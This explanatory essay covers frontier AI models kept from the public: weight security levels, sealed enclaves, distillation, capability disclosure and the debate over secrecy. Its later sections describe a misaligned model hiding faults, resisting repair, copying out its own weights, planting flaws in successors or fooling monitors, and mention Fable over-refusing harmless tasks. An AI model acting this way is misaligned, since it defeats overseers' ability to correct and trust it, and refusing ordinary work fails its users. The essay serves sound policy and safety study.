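# When the strongest AI models are withheld: what outsiders can know, who can oversee them, and how rivals respond

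## What it means to withhold the strongest AI model

A *withheld model* is one that its developer has built but does not offer to the general public. The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to their models rather than the models themselves. A customer sends a question or task over the internet to a model running on computers the company controls, and gets the output back. The company can offer its strongest model or a weaker one, and customers have no direct way to check what else it has.

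Most withheld models are abandoned experiments or early versions of products, and they attract little interest. The dispute is about frontier models. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, uses that term for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones existing when they were developed. Models lose the label as stronger ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but stopped being one long ago. The definition doesn't depend on release, so a model unknown outside the company that developed it can also be a frontier model.

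### Weights, distillation and derivatives

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, software has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Anyone who loads the finished weights onto suitable chips, together with the much shorter description of how to combine them (the architecture), has a working copy of the model. According to RAND, the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

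Abilities can also pass from one model to another without anyone transferring weights. In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, records the answers, and trains a second, usually smaller model to give the same ones. According to Quanta Magazine, Google's language model BERT, unveiled in 2018, was big and costly to run, and within a year other developers had distilled it into DistilBERT. According to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, DistilBERT had just over half of BERT's weights, ran about 60% faster and kept roughly 97% of its performance on standard tests. Those tests date from 2019, and it would be rash to assume similar results for a model that works on a research problem for a week.

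Developers distil their own flagship models to get cheaper or more specialised versions. Outsiders can also distil a public model by querying it on a large scale. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warns that outsiders who do this may copy the model's abilities without its safety measures.

A *derivative* is any weaker or more restricted model made from a stronger one. It may be a distilled model like DistilBERT, or a copy of the original trained further, for instance to refuse certain requests. The developer may also leave the weights unchanged and build safeguards around them. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate filtering systems pass requests about hacking or biology to an older model.

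A company may use its strongest model internally while withholding it from the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. One of their examples is TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool that Meta used on Instagram and Facebook and offered to nobody else. They suspect that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, since researchers routinely experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They acknowledge that this is partly guesswork, because companies publish so little about internal use. If they are right, a withheld model may be both more capable than the public version and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

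### Why developers lock the weights away

Building a frontier model from scratch takes data, chips, research skill and a lot of money. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of frontier training runs close to $1 billion. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that, but still has to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and pay to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

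Theft also ends the developer's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot monitor, shut off or recall a stolen copy on somebody else's machines. A thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart warned in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

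How much security a withheld model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND set out five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
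| SL3 | Crime syndicates and the company's own insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

SL4 is meant to stop the routine espionage that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop even the handful of operations they care about most. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps attempting parts of SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology hosts the cross-industry task force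 and describes it in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to.

### Inside a sealed enclave

The task force published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims at 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its design centres on the weight enclave.

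An enclave is a group of machines in a single building that hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. The company keeps few copies of the weights so that it has few places to guard. Staff and research programs work on a larger surrounding network that has no internet connection. Data leaves the enclave through a narrow channel whose capacity is fixed by hardware, so an intruder who controls all the software still cannot widen it. Anything too big for the channel has to travel on encrypted disks.

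An example with invented round numbers shows why the narrow channel works. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware can send out 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who has beaten every other defence and has sole use of the channel needs about 230 days to copy the weights, or less if a compressed copy will do. That rate also carries around 17,000 words of text a second, enough for more than 300 people to hold brisk conversations with the model at once. If the company wants to serve three million conversations at once, it needs a channel some ten thousand times as wide, and a thief could use that to copy the weights in about half an hour.

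The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that barely hinders legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to ordinary work. Going by the numbers above, the damage depends largely on the type of work, because a cap that is a nuisance for a few hundred researchers would make a mass-market product unviable.

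A developer might therefore seal its best model and serve the public only derivatives. In 2024, RAND hoped that specialised hardware would let companies serve customers from a model under SL5 protection. A year later, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at all at that level. The 2026 draft allows no publicly accessible component anywhere on the SL5 network, and it treats the model's outputs as assets to protect because rivals could use them for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own research, which would earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it. Sealing the model would cost a developer that relies on subscriptions much more.

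The kind of derivative a developer serves affects how well the full model's weights are protected from theft. A distilled model has its own weights, so the developer can keep them on ordinary connected servers, and a thief who takes them gets only the derivative. A filtered version such as Fable lacks this protection because it runs on the full weights, which must therefore be on servers that public requests can reach. Smaller models also cost less to run, though customers want the best one.

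An enclave protects the file that holds a model's weights, but some of a developer's strength comes from research methods that are not in that file. These methods are found in source code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, and some can be revealed in a brief conversation. A rival who learns one still has to pay for a training run, but perhaps a cheaper one.

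### Four things a developer can hide

A company can decide separately whether to lock up a model's weights, hide that the model exists, hide what it can do, and hide what the company uses it for. These decisions are easy to mistake for a single one because a company that locks up the weights and says nothing about the model does all four at once.

Larkfield, an invented company, finishes training a model in January, moves the weights into an SL5 enclave, and announces the same day that the model exists. In March it publishes a test report, smaller than a photo file, on how often the model breaks into a practice network, how well it plans a virology experiment, and where it fails. In April it reports that the model now writes most of Larkfield's research code and that staff have barred it from accessing its own training data. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and no part of the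 weights has left the enclave.

In its March report, Larkfield practiced *capability disclosure*, which means telling outsiders what a model can do without giving them the model or its weights. The two months before the report are the *disclosure lag*, the time between a capability first existing and outsiders learning of it. If Larkfield had said nothing, the system would be an *undisclosed model*, a withheld model whose existence or abilities are unknown outside the developer. If readers distrust Larkfield's account of its own model, the company can let in an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who has access comparable to that of its staff and can run the tests on site.

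Thieves may learn where to look from the announcement, so secrecy could offer some protection to a company at SL2 or SL3. It adds much less at SL5, which by definition must withstand an attacker who has already made the company a top priority. Protecting the weights is therefore a weak reason for Larkfield to stay silent, though it may have other reasons, above all its rivals.

The four are not fully separable, because publishing a model's abilities or uses reveals that it exists. Otherwise companies can combine them freely, and some have. In the summer of 2025, outsiders knew that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in the most prestigious mathematics competition, though the model was still months from release. People outside Meta learned from an academic paper what TestGen-LLM was doing, but they could not use it. The opposite also happens, when a company keeps models secret but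 fails to secure access to them. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

A developer can also choose who receives each piece of information. It might share test results with a government agency, announce to the public only that the model exists, and not disclose how it uses the model internally.

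### How a gap opens

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between a developer's best model and its best public one. Ordinary delay is enough to produce it, because developers spend months testing and adjusting a model before they release it. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. Releasing a model closes the gap, but rarely for long, because the next model is usually already in development. A company that releases models on a steady schedule therefore has a capability gap most of the time, even if it never decided to hide anything.

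After a developer releases a restricted version of a model, a gap remains between the public version and the strongest one. Anthropic's current pair, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), shares a single underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The gap in this case is mainly in a few sensitive subjects. If a developer instead keeps the original private and offers the public a model distilled from it, the public version may be weaker at everything, and customers will find it harder to tell by how much.

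Indefinite withholding means that a model has no planned release date. Sometimes this is the business plan. Stix and colleagues infer that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build only a safe superintelligence, will very likely keep every earlier model to itself. They and AI Frontiers also expect other companies to have a commercial reason to withhold models, since a model that can do AI research is worth a great deal to its owner and would be worth as much to a competitor who could rent it. Fear about safety is another motive. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff consider some models too powerful ever to release, though neither company has to act on its employees' views.

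For the first few months, outsiders cannot tell a delayed release from indefinite withholding without information that only the developer has, and either can turn into the other without an announcement. Locking the weights in an enclave determines who can run the model, but not who should know that it exists, what it can do and what work it is doing. That group could be the public, legislators, a few officials, rival developers or only the people who built it.

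## The case for sealing the model and saying little about it

The most restrictive position is that only the people who build or guard a model should know what it can do. The arguments for it come mostly from people who hold only part of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding weights and research methods in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), examined how openness could make a race between developers more dangerous. Safe Superintelligence has gone furthest in practice, releasing no model in its first two years. Their case for locking up weights and methods is much stronger than the case for hiding what a model can do.

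### Weights, methods and access

Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as its developer starts using it to build its successors. A country that had been far behind could run the stolen copy on its own chips and catch up. Both sides would then race at full speed, and the developer would lose the time it had meant to spend on safety. Security against theft also helps against a model that tries to copy its own weights out. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people entering the field, lists this threat alongside theft by terrorists and states.

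A lead matters for safety because it lets a developer pause without being overtaken. Bostrom imagined a control method for advanced AI that takes six months to design, build and test, and that nobody can begin until the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could finish this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place to a rival that might skip it. The same problem arises if safety measures reduce performance, for example by making the AI run a hundred times slower. Aschenbrenner argued similarly that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. Both arguments show that a leading developer could use its lead for safety, but not that it would.

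Stolen research methods can also wipe out a lead. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that the secrets American companies were developing could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, suggested that testing new ideas may not take much computing power either. He recalled that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. When Patel asked how machines might learn as quickly and robustly as people do, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

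Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep such secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. His example was trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

Keeping customers away from a model also protects it from distillation, because rivals get no outputs to train on. This is a reason to restrict access but not to hide the model's abilities, since rivals can't distil a test report. Larkfield's report gave the model's success rates without the huge collection of worked answers a rival would need for training. The protection is also incomplete if the developer sells a distilled version of its best model, since rivals can distil that.

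Strict security slows AI development. Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as an example and argued that a country is better off keeping 90% of its pace than letting rivals steal everything. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a large slowdown in both safety and capabilities research, which would weaken the case for protecting a lead to allow more safety work. Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, suggests that securing AI companies might even do harm. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from paying to develop one, so better security may encourage the investment that worries people. The record so far counts against this, since companies spent heavily on training runs even while their security was weak.

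### What silence about abilities adds

A short report on what a model can do may help rivals even if it contains no technical detail, because it shows them that the capability is achievable. Suppose Larkfield's breakthrough came from one of ten plausible research directions, and a rival would have to spend $100 million to test each. The rival values success at $1.5 billion but sees only a 20% chance that any of the ten works. Searching isn't worthwhile, because the expected gain is $300 million and the expected cost is about $910 million. The rival would probably pay for all ten tests and find nothing.

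Once Larkfield publishes its report, the rival learns that one of the ten directions works. It can expect to find the right one after five or six tests, for about $550 million, and it has a document to show investors. If the report also reveals which direction Larkfield took, the cost drops to $100 million. People who oppose disclosure expect that internal test results, outside access and staff who may talk freely would together leak enough to point competitors towards the right research and help them raise very large sums.

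The argument is weaker when the rival already expected success. By the same arithmetic, a rival that had put the chance of success at 90% would have started searching without the report. Competitors and their investors learn little from an announcement that a model is somewhat better at tasks on which all models have been improving. So the argument is strongest for a surprising result from an unfamiliar method, and much weaker for the next step in a trend that everyone can see.

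Aschenbrenner gave an example of secrecy misleading a rival. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was a workable material for controlling a nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement that seemed to rule graphite out. The Germans had no published figure to check it against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed their bomb project. But Fermi withheld a finding about which of two routes would work, and the modern equivalent of that is a research method. The example supports hiding a model's abilities only where those abilities would show a rival which route to take.

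Rivals may also hurry if they learn that someone is ahead. In a simple mathematical model that Bostrom built with two colleagues, more transparency about capabilities made the race worse even when it revealed nothing about design. He still called the effect of openness about capabilities mixed, because it also lets governments and the public prepare, and better forecasts of the danger could bring more money into safety research. He was far more worried about openness on science and source code, which gives competitors something they can use.

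Some people who once feared that announcements would speed up rivals now think those rivals are already going as fast as they can. The best reply is that how fast a rival can go depends on its budget, which investors or a government can increase after a dramatic announcement. Defenders of silence also worry that a general duty to disclose would transfer knowledge from careful companies to reckless ones, if the companies that guard their secrets best are also the most careful about safety. This matters only if careful companies do more safety work when they are further ahead, which nobody has shown.

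An unknown model may attract fewer thieves. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China's government probably did not yet take artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at intellectual work) seriously enough to use its most extreme espionage methods. American companies therefore had to stay ahead only of the effort China was actually making. If so, a startling announcement could prompt China to make its full effort before the defences are ready. Aschenbrenner did not draw this conclusion himself, and he set out the military importance of AGI publicly in a book-length manuscript.

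He also expected the lull to end within a few years. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* likewise calls it quite likely that states will increasingly target companies developing AGI, because of the military advantages and valuable trade secrets. A famous company cannot hide that it is worth stealing from, but it may be able to hide for some months that a theft would be especially worthwhile now.

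Saying little also gives a developer time to find a model's flaws and warn people the model could harm. If a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, its developer can tell the makers of that software first, as security researchers commonly do with single flaws. In the recent cases, though, access was restricted but the public knew about the models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI announced that preview openly and released the model to everyone in July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Individual flaws clearly should stay secret until someone has fixed them. Hiding a model's general ability helps only if the news alone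 would prompt attackers to try something new, and it also gives defenders less reason to hurry.

### A company that kept quiet

Safe Superintelligence gives a different reason for withholding its models, which is to focus on research rather than to guard against spies. Its website describes it as a "straight-shot" laboratory with a single product and a business model that protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described the market as a rat race that forces everyone in it to make difficult trade-offs. A company that stays out can concentrate on research and enter the market only when it is ready.

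He argued that this also saves money. Other companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and many of their staff work on sales and product features, so the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by then would go further than it seemed. Patel countered with public estimates that companies such as OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. The rat race is a reason to have no customers, but it doesn't settle how much a company should tell everyone else, since a company with no customers can still publish what its models can do.

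Fortune (2025) reported that little was known about Safe Superintelligence beyond its stated aim. Eighteen months later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still described the company's operations as a mystery, although it had raised $7 billion by then. But in July 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had become a partner after getting "rare access" to the company's research. NVIDIA sells chips to most of the large AI developers, so a supplier to Safe Superintelligence's rivals had seen more of its research than the public had.

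Sutskever has moved some way from the original plan. He told Patel that people find powerful AI very hard to imagine, that reading about it cannot compare with seeing it work, and that he now put more weight on releasing it gradually and in advance. He said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. By late August 2026, according to Globes, investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and one of them said that a first model was due within days. It seems hard for a company that depends on investors' money to stay silent for long. It also looks less likely than it did in 2025 that the company will keep every model short of superintelligence to itself.

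### What spies may already know

Much of the case for silence fails if the rivals who matter most can read a developer's files. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who guesses that China has penetrated every American AI company and gets "nightly downloads" of their research. Aschenbrenner himself describes thousands of people with access to important secrets, hardly any background checks, and researchers who discuss their work at parties. Under those conditions, a company that says nothing hides its models' abilities mainly from the public and legislators, much as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress while Soviet spies followed it.

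Defenders of silence can fairly reply that not every rival is a great power. American companies probably can't spy on one another as well as a state intelligence service could, and start-ups and developers of freely downloadable models are even less able to. Silence can slow all of them down even if Beijing knows everything. Secret knowledge is also harder to use than public knowledge. Even if an intelligence agency knows what Larkfield has built, a private company in the same country can't show a stolen file to its investors.

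How much silence helps to protect the weights or hide the model's abilities also depends on how good the security is. Silence helps to protect the weights mainly while security is poor, when a capable state probably knows about the model already. At SL5, silence adds little protection for the weights, but it starts to hide the model's abilities from states as well, provided that staff and research networks are equally well protected. A developer that wants secrecy for competitive reasons would therefore gain most from silence once it no longer needs it to prevent theft. The model is also likely to be at its most powerful then, and outsiders have the most reason to want to know about it.

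The value of the remaining lead depends partly on timing. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the assumptions behind the claim in *Situational Awareness* that AGI is close need more scrutiny. The argument about leads could still hold if AGI arrives later, since it requires only a model that speeds up AI research enough for a few months' head start to grow. If AI research speeds up less than that, a few months' lead gives a developer less to protect, and keeping everyone else uninformed is harder to justify.

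### The developer's own interest

The arguments for silence are convenient for the companies that make them, because a developer that says little about a powerful model avoids public alarm and awkward questions from regulators. Bostrom pointed out that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely, because a government would see when and where to step in. A company might sincerely believe that its silence protects the world from a race when it mostly shields the company from government intervention.

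Developers may have a motive to favor secrecy, but that does not refute the argument for it, and they also have strong reasons to talk. Bostrom lists recruitment and prestige among the private benefits of openness, and a company that needs billions of dollars has to impress investors. A company that stays quiet gives up some of these benefits, but NVIDIA's access to Safe Superintelligence suggests that the loss can be small, since a company can show its work to a few investors in private and tell the public nothing.

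Self-deception is a harder objection to answer. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a model works and much less on whether it is safe, so Bostrom thought they could more easily fool themselves about safety. He added that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. A sealed and silent project excludes the outsiders most likely to correct such mistakes. Its defenders' best reply is the partial openness Bostrom favoured, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. An embedded evaluator bound by confidentiality could do some of this without telling rivals anything, but if the model's existence is secret, the developer alone decides whether to invite one.

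## The case for sealing the weights but publishing what the model can do

A developer can keep a model's weights secure and still publish what the model can do. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for doing both in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superhuman AI. He wants to keep weights away from terrorists, but he worries more about how few people would know what a secret model was doing.

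### A few dozen insiders

Kokotajlo defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task. He sees a good chance that a company will train one before the decade ends, and he expects that for some months only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know. The leaders would want to prolong the secrecy while the system automated their research and built stronger successors, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government order to stop. The project would also be easier to hide than earlier corporate secrets, because AI would do work that once needed many employees. He acknowledges that secrecy would fail if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

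That leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the system is *aligned*, meaning it has the goals and limits its makers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and some White House officials reads their findings and decides which warnings to act on. Suppose the researchers propose retraining the system so that people can follow its reasoning. Retraining would take time and money and produce a weaker system, and nobody is sure it would work. The leaders have a motive to say no, since they would rather believe they haven't been taking huge risks. They are also reluctant to ask outside experts, who might leak.

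People might notice and fix some kinds of misbehavior easily. But a system with the wrong goals might hide the fault or resist repair, and if it is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few of these failures. He compares AI developers with SpaceX, whose engineers understood their Starship rocket well and simulated each flight, yet kept losing rockets and learning from the losses. AI developers understand their systems far less well and may not get a second attempt. He thinks a secret project would most likely produce a misaligned system that the insiders believe is aligned.

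If the insiders succeed, they control an obedient system more capable than any person. They could use it to take over the government, or for the smaller and more tempting purpose of protecting themselves from the law. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear prosecution for their earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

The argument about power is stronger than the argument about safety because it follows almost directly from the assumption that a small group has AGI and nobody else knows, whatever one thinks about alignment. The argument about safety also depends on outsiders catching mistakes that insiders miss, and on insiders listening to them. Kokotajlo expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but this is a guess. He concedes that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though they would hear arguments from more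 people.

### Why Kokotajlo gave up his earlier view

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because, much like today's defenders of silence, he feared an intense race won by a developer that skimped on safety or used its AGI to seize power. He now thinks that race is largely happening anyway, with rivals going about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects China's government to find out about a secret project even if the American public doesn't. Slowing down would then take an international agreement, which silence doesn't help bring about.

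He had also pictured openness as a single scale, from total secrecy to freely downloadable weights, so any step towards openness seemed a step towards giving terrorists the model. Once he separated the weights from knowledge about the model, he could favour locking up the weights and publishing the knowledge. Finally, he had hoped that good people would reach AGI first, but he came to think that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power it gave them.

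His claim about rivals is the most doubtful of these, because a dramatic announcement could bring them bigger budgets. Disclosure could still be justified if he is wrong, provided that closer scrutiny of the leading developer is worth some extra speed among the others. Kokotajlo accepts that publication would tell some bad actors things sooner, but thinks it is still worth doing. He also says he is surer of the problem than of any particular remedy.

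### A scoreboard, ten thousand researchers and a safety case

He wants chief executives to begin by saying publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promising not to do it. Company commitments and government rules would then make it hard to break that promise unnoticed. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would publish a table of its best internal results on every important ability. Outsiders could compare those results with the scores of the models on sale to see the capability gap.

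At least 10,000 outside researchers, such as academics, would also get access to every model the company still used internally. They would question the models over a heavily monitored connection to look for dangerous behaviour and study alignment, but would never hold the weights. The company would publish and regularly update a *safety case*, an argument for why it believes it isn't endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission.

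The strictest security would limit the researchers' access. A narrow channel that carries about 300 conversations at once could serve 10,000 researchers who took turns, but not thousands of automated tests running day and night. Researchers would probably also have to work from approved sites, since the draft SL5 standard keeps the public off the network. The company can still write the scoreboard and the safety case without connecting anybody to the model.

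Kokotajlo had worked out some of this earlier with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. The two disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but agreed about transparency. In their TIME article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, without explaining how the capability was achieved. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

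Anonymity would give less protection than it seems to. Rivals would still learn that the capability was achievable, and with so few frontier developers, they could often guess whose it was. Anonymity might still spare the company some attention from thieves and recruiters. The trigger for disclosure is a bigger problem. Ball and Kokotajlo would use the developer's own safety plan to decide what counts as a major capability, so a company that set its thresholds high would have little to report.

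In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests that companies release their highest internal scores at fixed intervals, for example every three months. She has in mind a company so far ahead that it can sell products only slightly better than its competitors' while hiding its most capable models. Reports tied to product releases would reveal little about such a company, a problem that fixed intervals avoid.

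Ball and Kokotajlo also propose that developers publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, so that users can tell a fault from intended behaviour. Developers would publish their safety cases too, with trade secrets removed, but would not need a regulator's approval. The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks. This protection would help the other measures work, because a company is less likely to publish a false score if the people who ran the test can safely contradict it.

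### What to disclose about internal use

Test scores reveal little about how a company uses a model. A weaker model that rewrites training code for days without supervision may be more dangerous than a stronger one that answers questions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can also use it.

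Under capabilities, a developer would give scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming and describe how its internal models differ from its public ones, including whether they belong to the same family. If an internal model is closely related to a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had. The developer would also report what share of its internal computing these models use, since a model given more time to work on a problem can do much more than its training alone suggests.

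Usage covers the tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last figure matters because a misaligned model could plant flaws in its successor. Companies have already disclosed some of this. OpenAI, for example, has said its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex.

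Charnock and colleagues divide safety mitigations into training that shapes a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually describe the training without creating a weakness, but a detailed description of its monitoring software might help a hacker, or even a misaligned model, get past it. Outsiders therefore need to know that someone has tried hard to fool the monitors, but most don't need to know which tricks worked.

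Governance means the company's rules on who can use the model, what they can't use it for, which worrying behaviours to watch for and what to do if one appears. For example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model widely. Knowing this, an outsider can ask whether a day was long enough.

The table lists eight possible disclosures. A rival would probably learn most from the computing power figures, while a thief would care more about safeguards and who has access.

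| Disclosure | What an overseer learns | What a rival or thief gains | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in AI research and coding | Whether the model has become much better at automating AI research | Proof that a level of ability is achievable | Publish the score without the method |
| How internal models differ from public ones | The size of the capability gap, field by field | A sign of what is worth stealing or copying | Broad summary for the public, details for regulators |
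| Model family | Which safety training and faults the models may share | Early news of a new training run | Tell auditors first and the public after a short delay |
| Tasks and time without supervision | How far a fault could spread before anyone noticed | Ideas for using AI in research | Name the kinds of task and keep exact workflows confidential |
| Share of training changes that experts review | Whether sabotage or errors could reach the next model | A hint about where oversight is thin | Confidential report if the figure exposes a weakness |
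| Safeguards and stress tests | Whether the defences hold up under attack | Clues for getting past them | Public outline, with test details sent over secure channels |
| Access and forbidden uses | Insider risk and how few people control the model | People to bribe or hack | Approximate numbers and ranks, no names |
| Compute allocation | How quickly the company is shifting to automated research | Its strategy, and a reason to speed up | Rough or rescaled figures, or a confidential report |

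Delaying publication works well for news of a training run, which loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale, but badly for a dangerous ability, because outsiders need time to prepare. Summaries can come out quickly, but a company can write "we monitor internal use" whether its monitoring is good or poor. Confidential reports can be both quick and detailed, but only a few officials and evaluators see them.

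Charnock and colleagues rely heavily on that last option and would let companies decide for now what to make public. This addresses less of the problem Kokotajlo describes. A regulator who reads a full report may catch a mistake, but the public still doesn't know what the company has built, and outside scientists can't examine it. But the proposal requires much less of companies, which makes it easier to adopt.

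If companies won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would have them start with four items: the differences between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, the behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses, and the share of training changes that experts review. The list omits computing power. They acknowledge that a sudden shift of computing power towards internal use could alarm competitors into automating faster, so publishing that figure might encourage the acceleration it is best at revealing.

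Deciding what to publish is harder for surprising breakthroughs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that rivals would gain little from most disclosures about general AI progress, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know the technical trends already. They want companies to publish such information voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the principles that models follow. But they make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. Rivals would most like to have these results, and the public is least likely to expect them. In most cases, a company could inform the public without giving rivals much help by announcing the ability and withholding the method. This would not work where the news alone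 would send rivals in the right direction.

### Misuse by researchers with access

A hostile state that controlled just one of the 10,000 accounts in Kokotajlo's plan couldn't download the weights over the monitored connection, but it could ask the model for help with a cyberattack or collect its answers for distillation. A cap on use would limit distillation. If each researcher could draw a million tokens a month, one compromised account would yield about 750,000 words a month, which is very little for training a frontier model. But a hundred compromised accounts would yield 75 million. A low cap would also frustrate honest researchers who run large experiments.

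Harmful requests are harder to police, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon has to ask for that help, and software that looks only at the request can't tell the researcher from a criminal. The company can vet users beforehand, keep records and have staff read a sample of conversations, all of which are easier with thousands of users than with millions.

Filters don't solve the problem, because they also block legitimate work. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (July 2026) warned of a widening gap between what company employees and outside safety researchers can use. In the discussion that followed, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported that Fable often refused harmless tasks such as reviewing documents. Someone familiar with the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote that permanent filters of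 this kind would badly hamper its measurements of AI research ability. OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for pre-release testing. So at least one company was willing to give a single evaluator this access, but giving it to 10,000 people would require far more trust.

How many organisations should get access depends on what the access is for. Nardo leaves open whether three to five could provide most of the benefit or whether each additional one would still add a lot. A handful of evaluators with the right to publish would probably be enough to confirm a company's scores. Finding unexpected faults takes many more people with different ideas, some of whom will want to retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. That kind of access reveals more trade secrets and makes safeguards easier to remove.

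### Selective reporting

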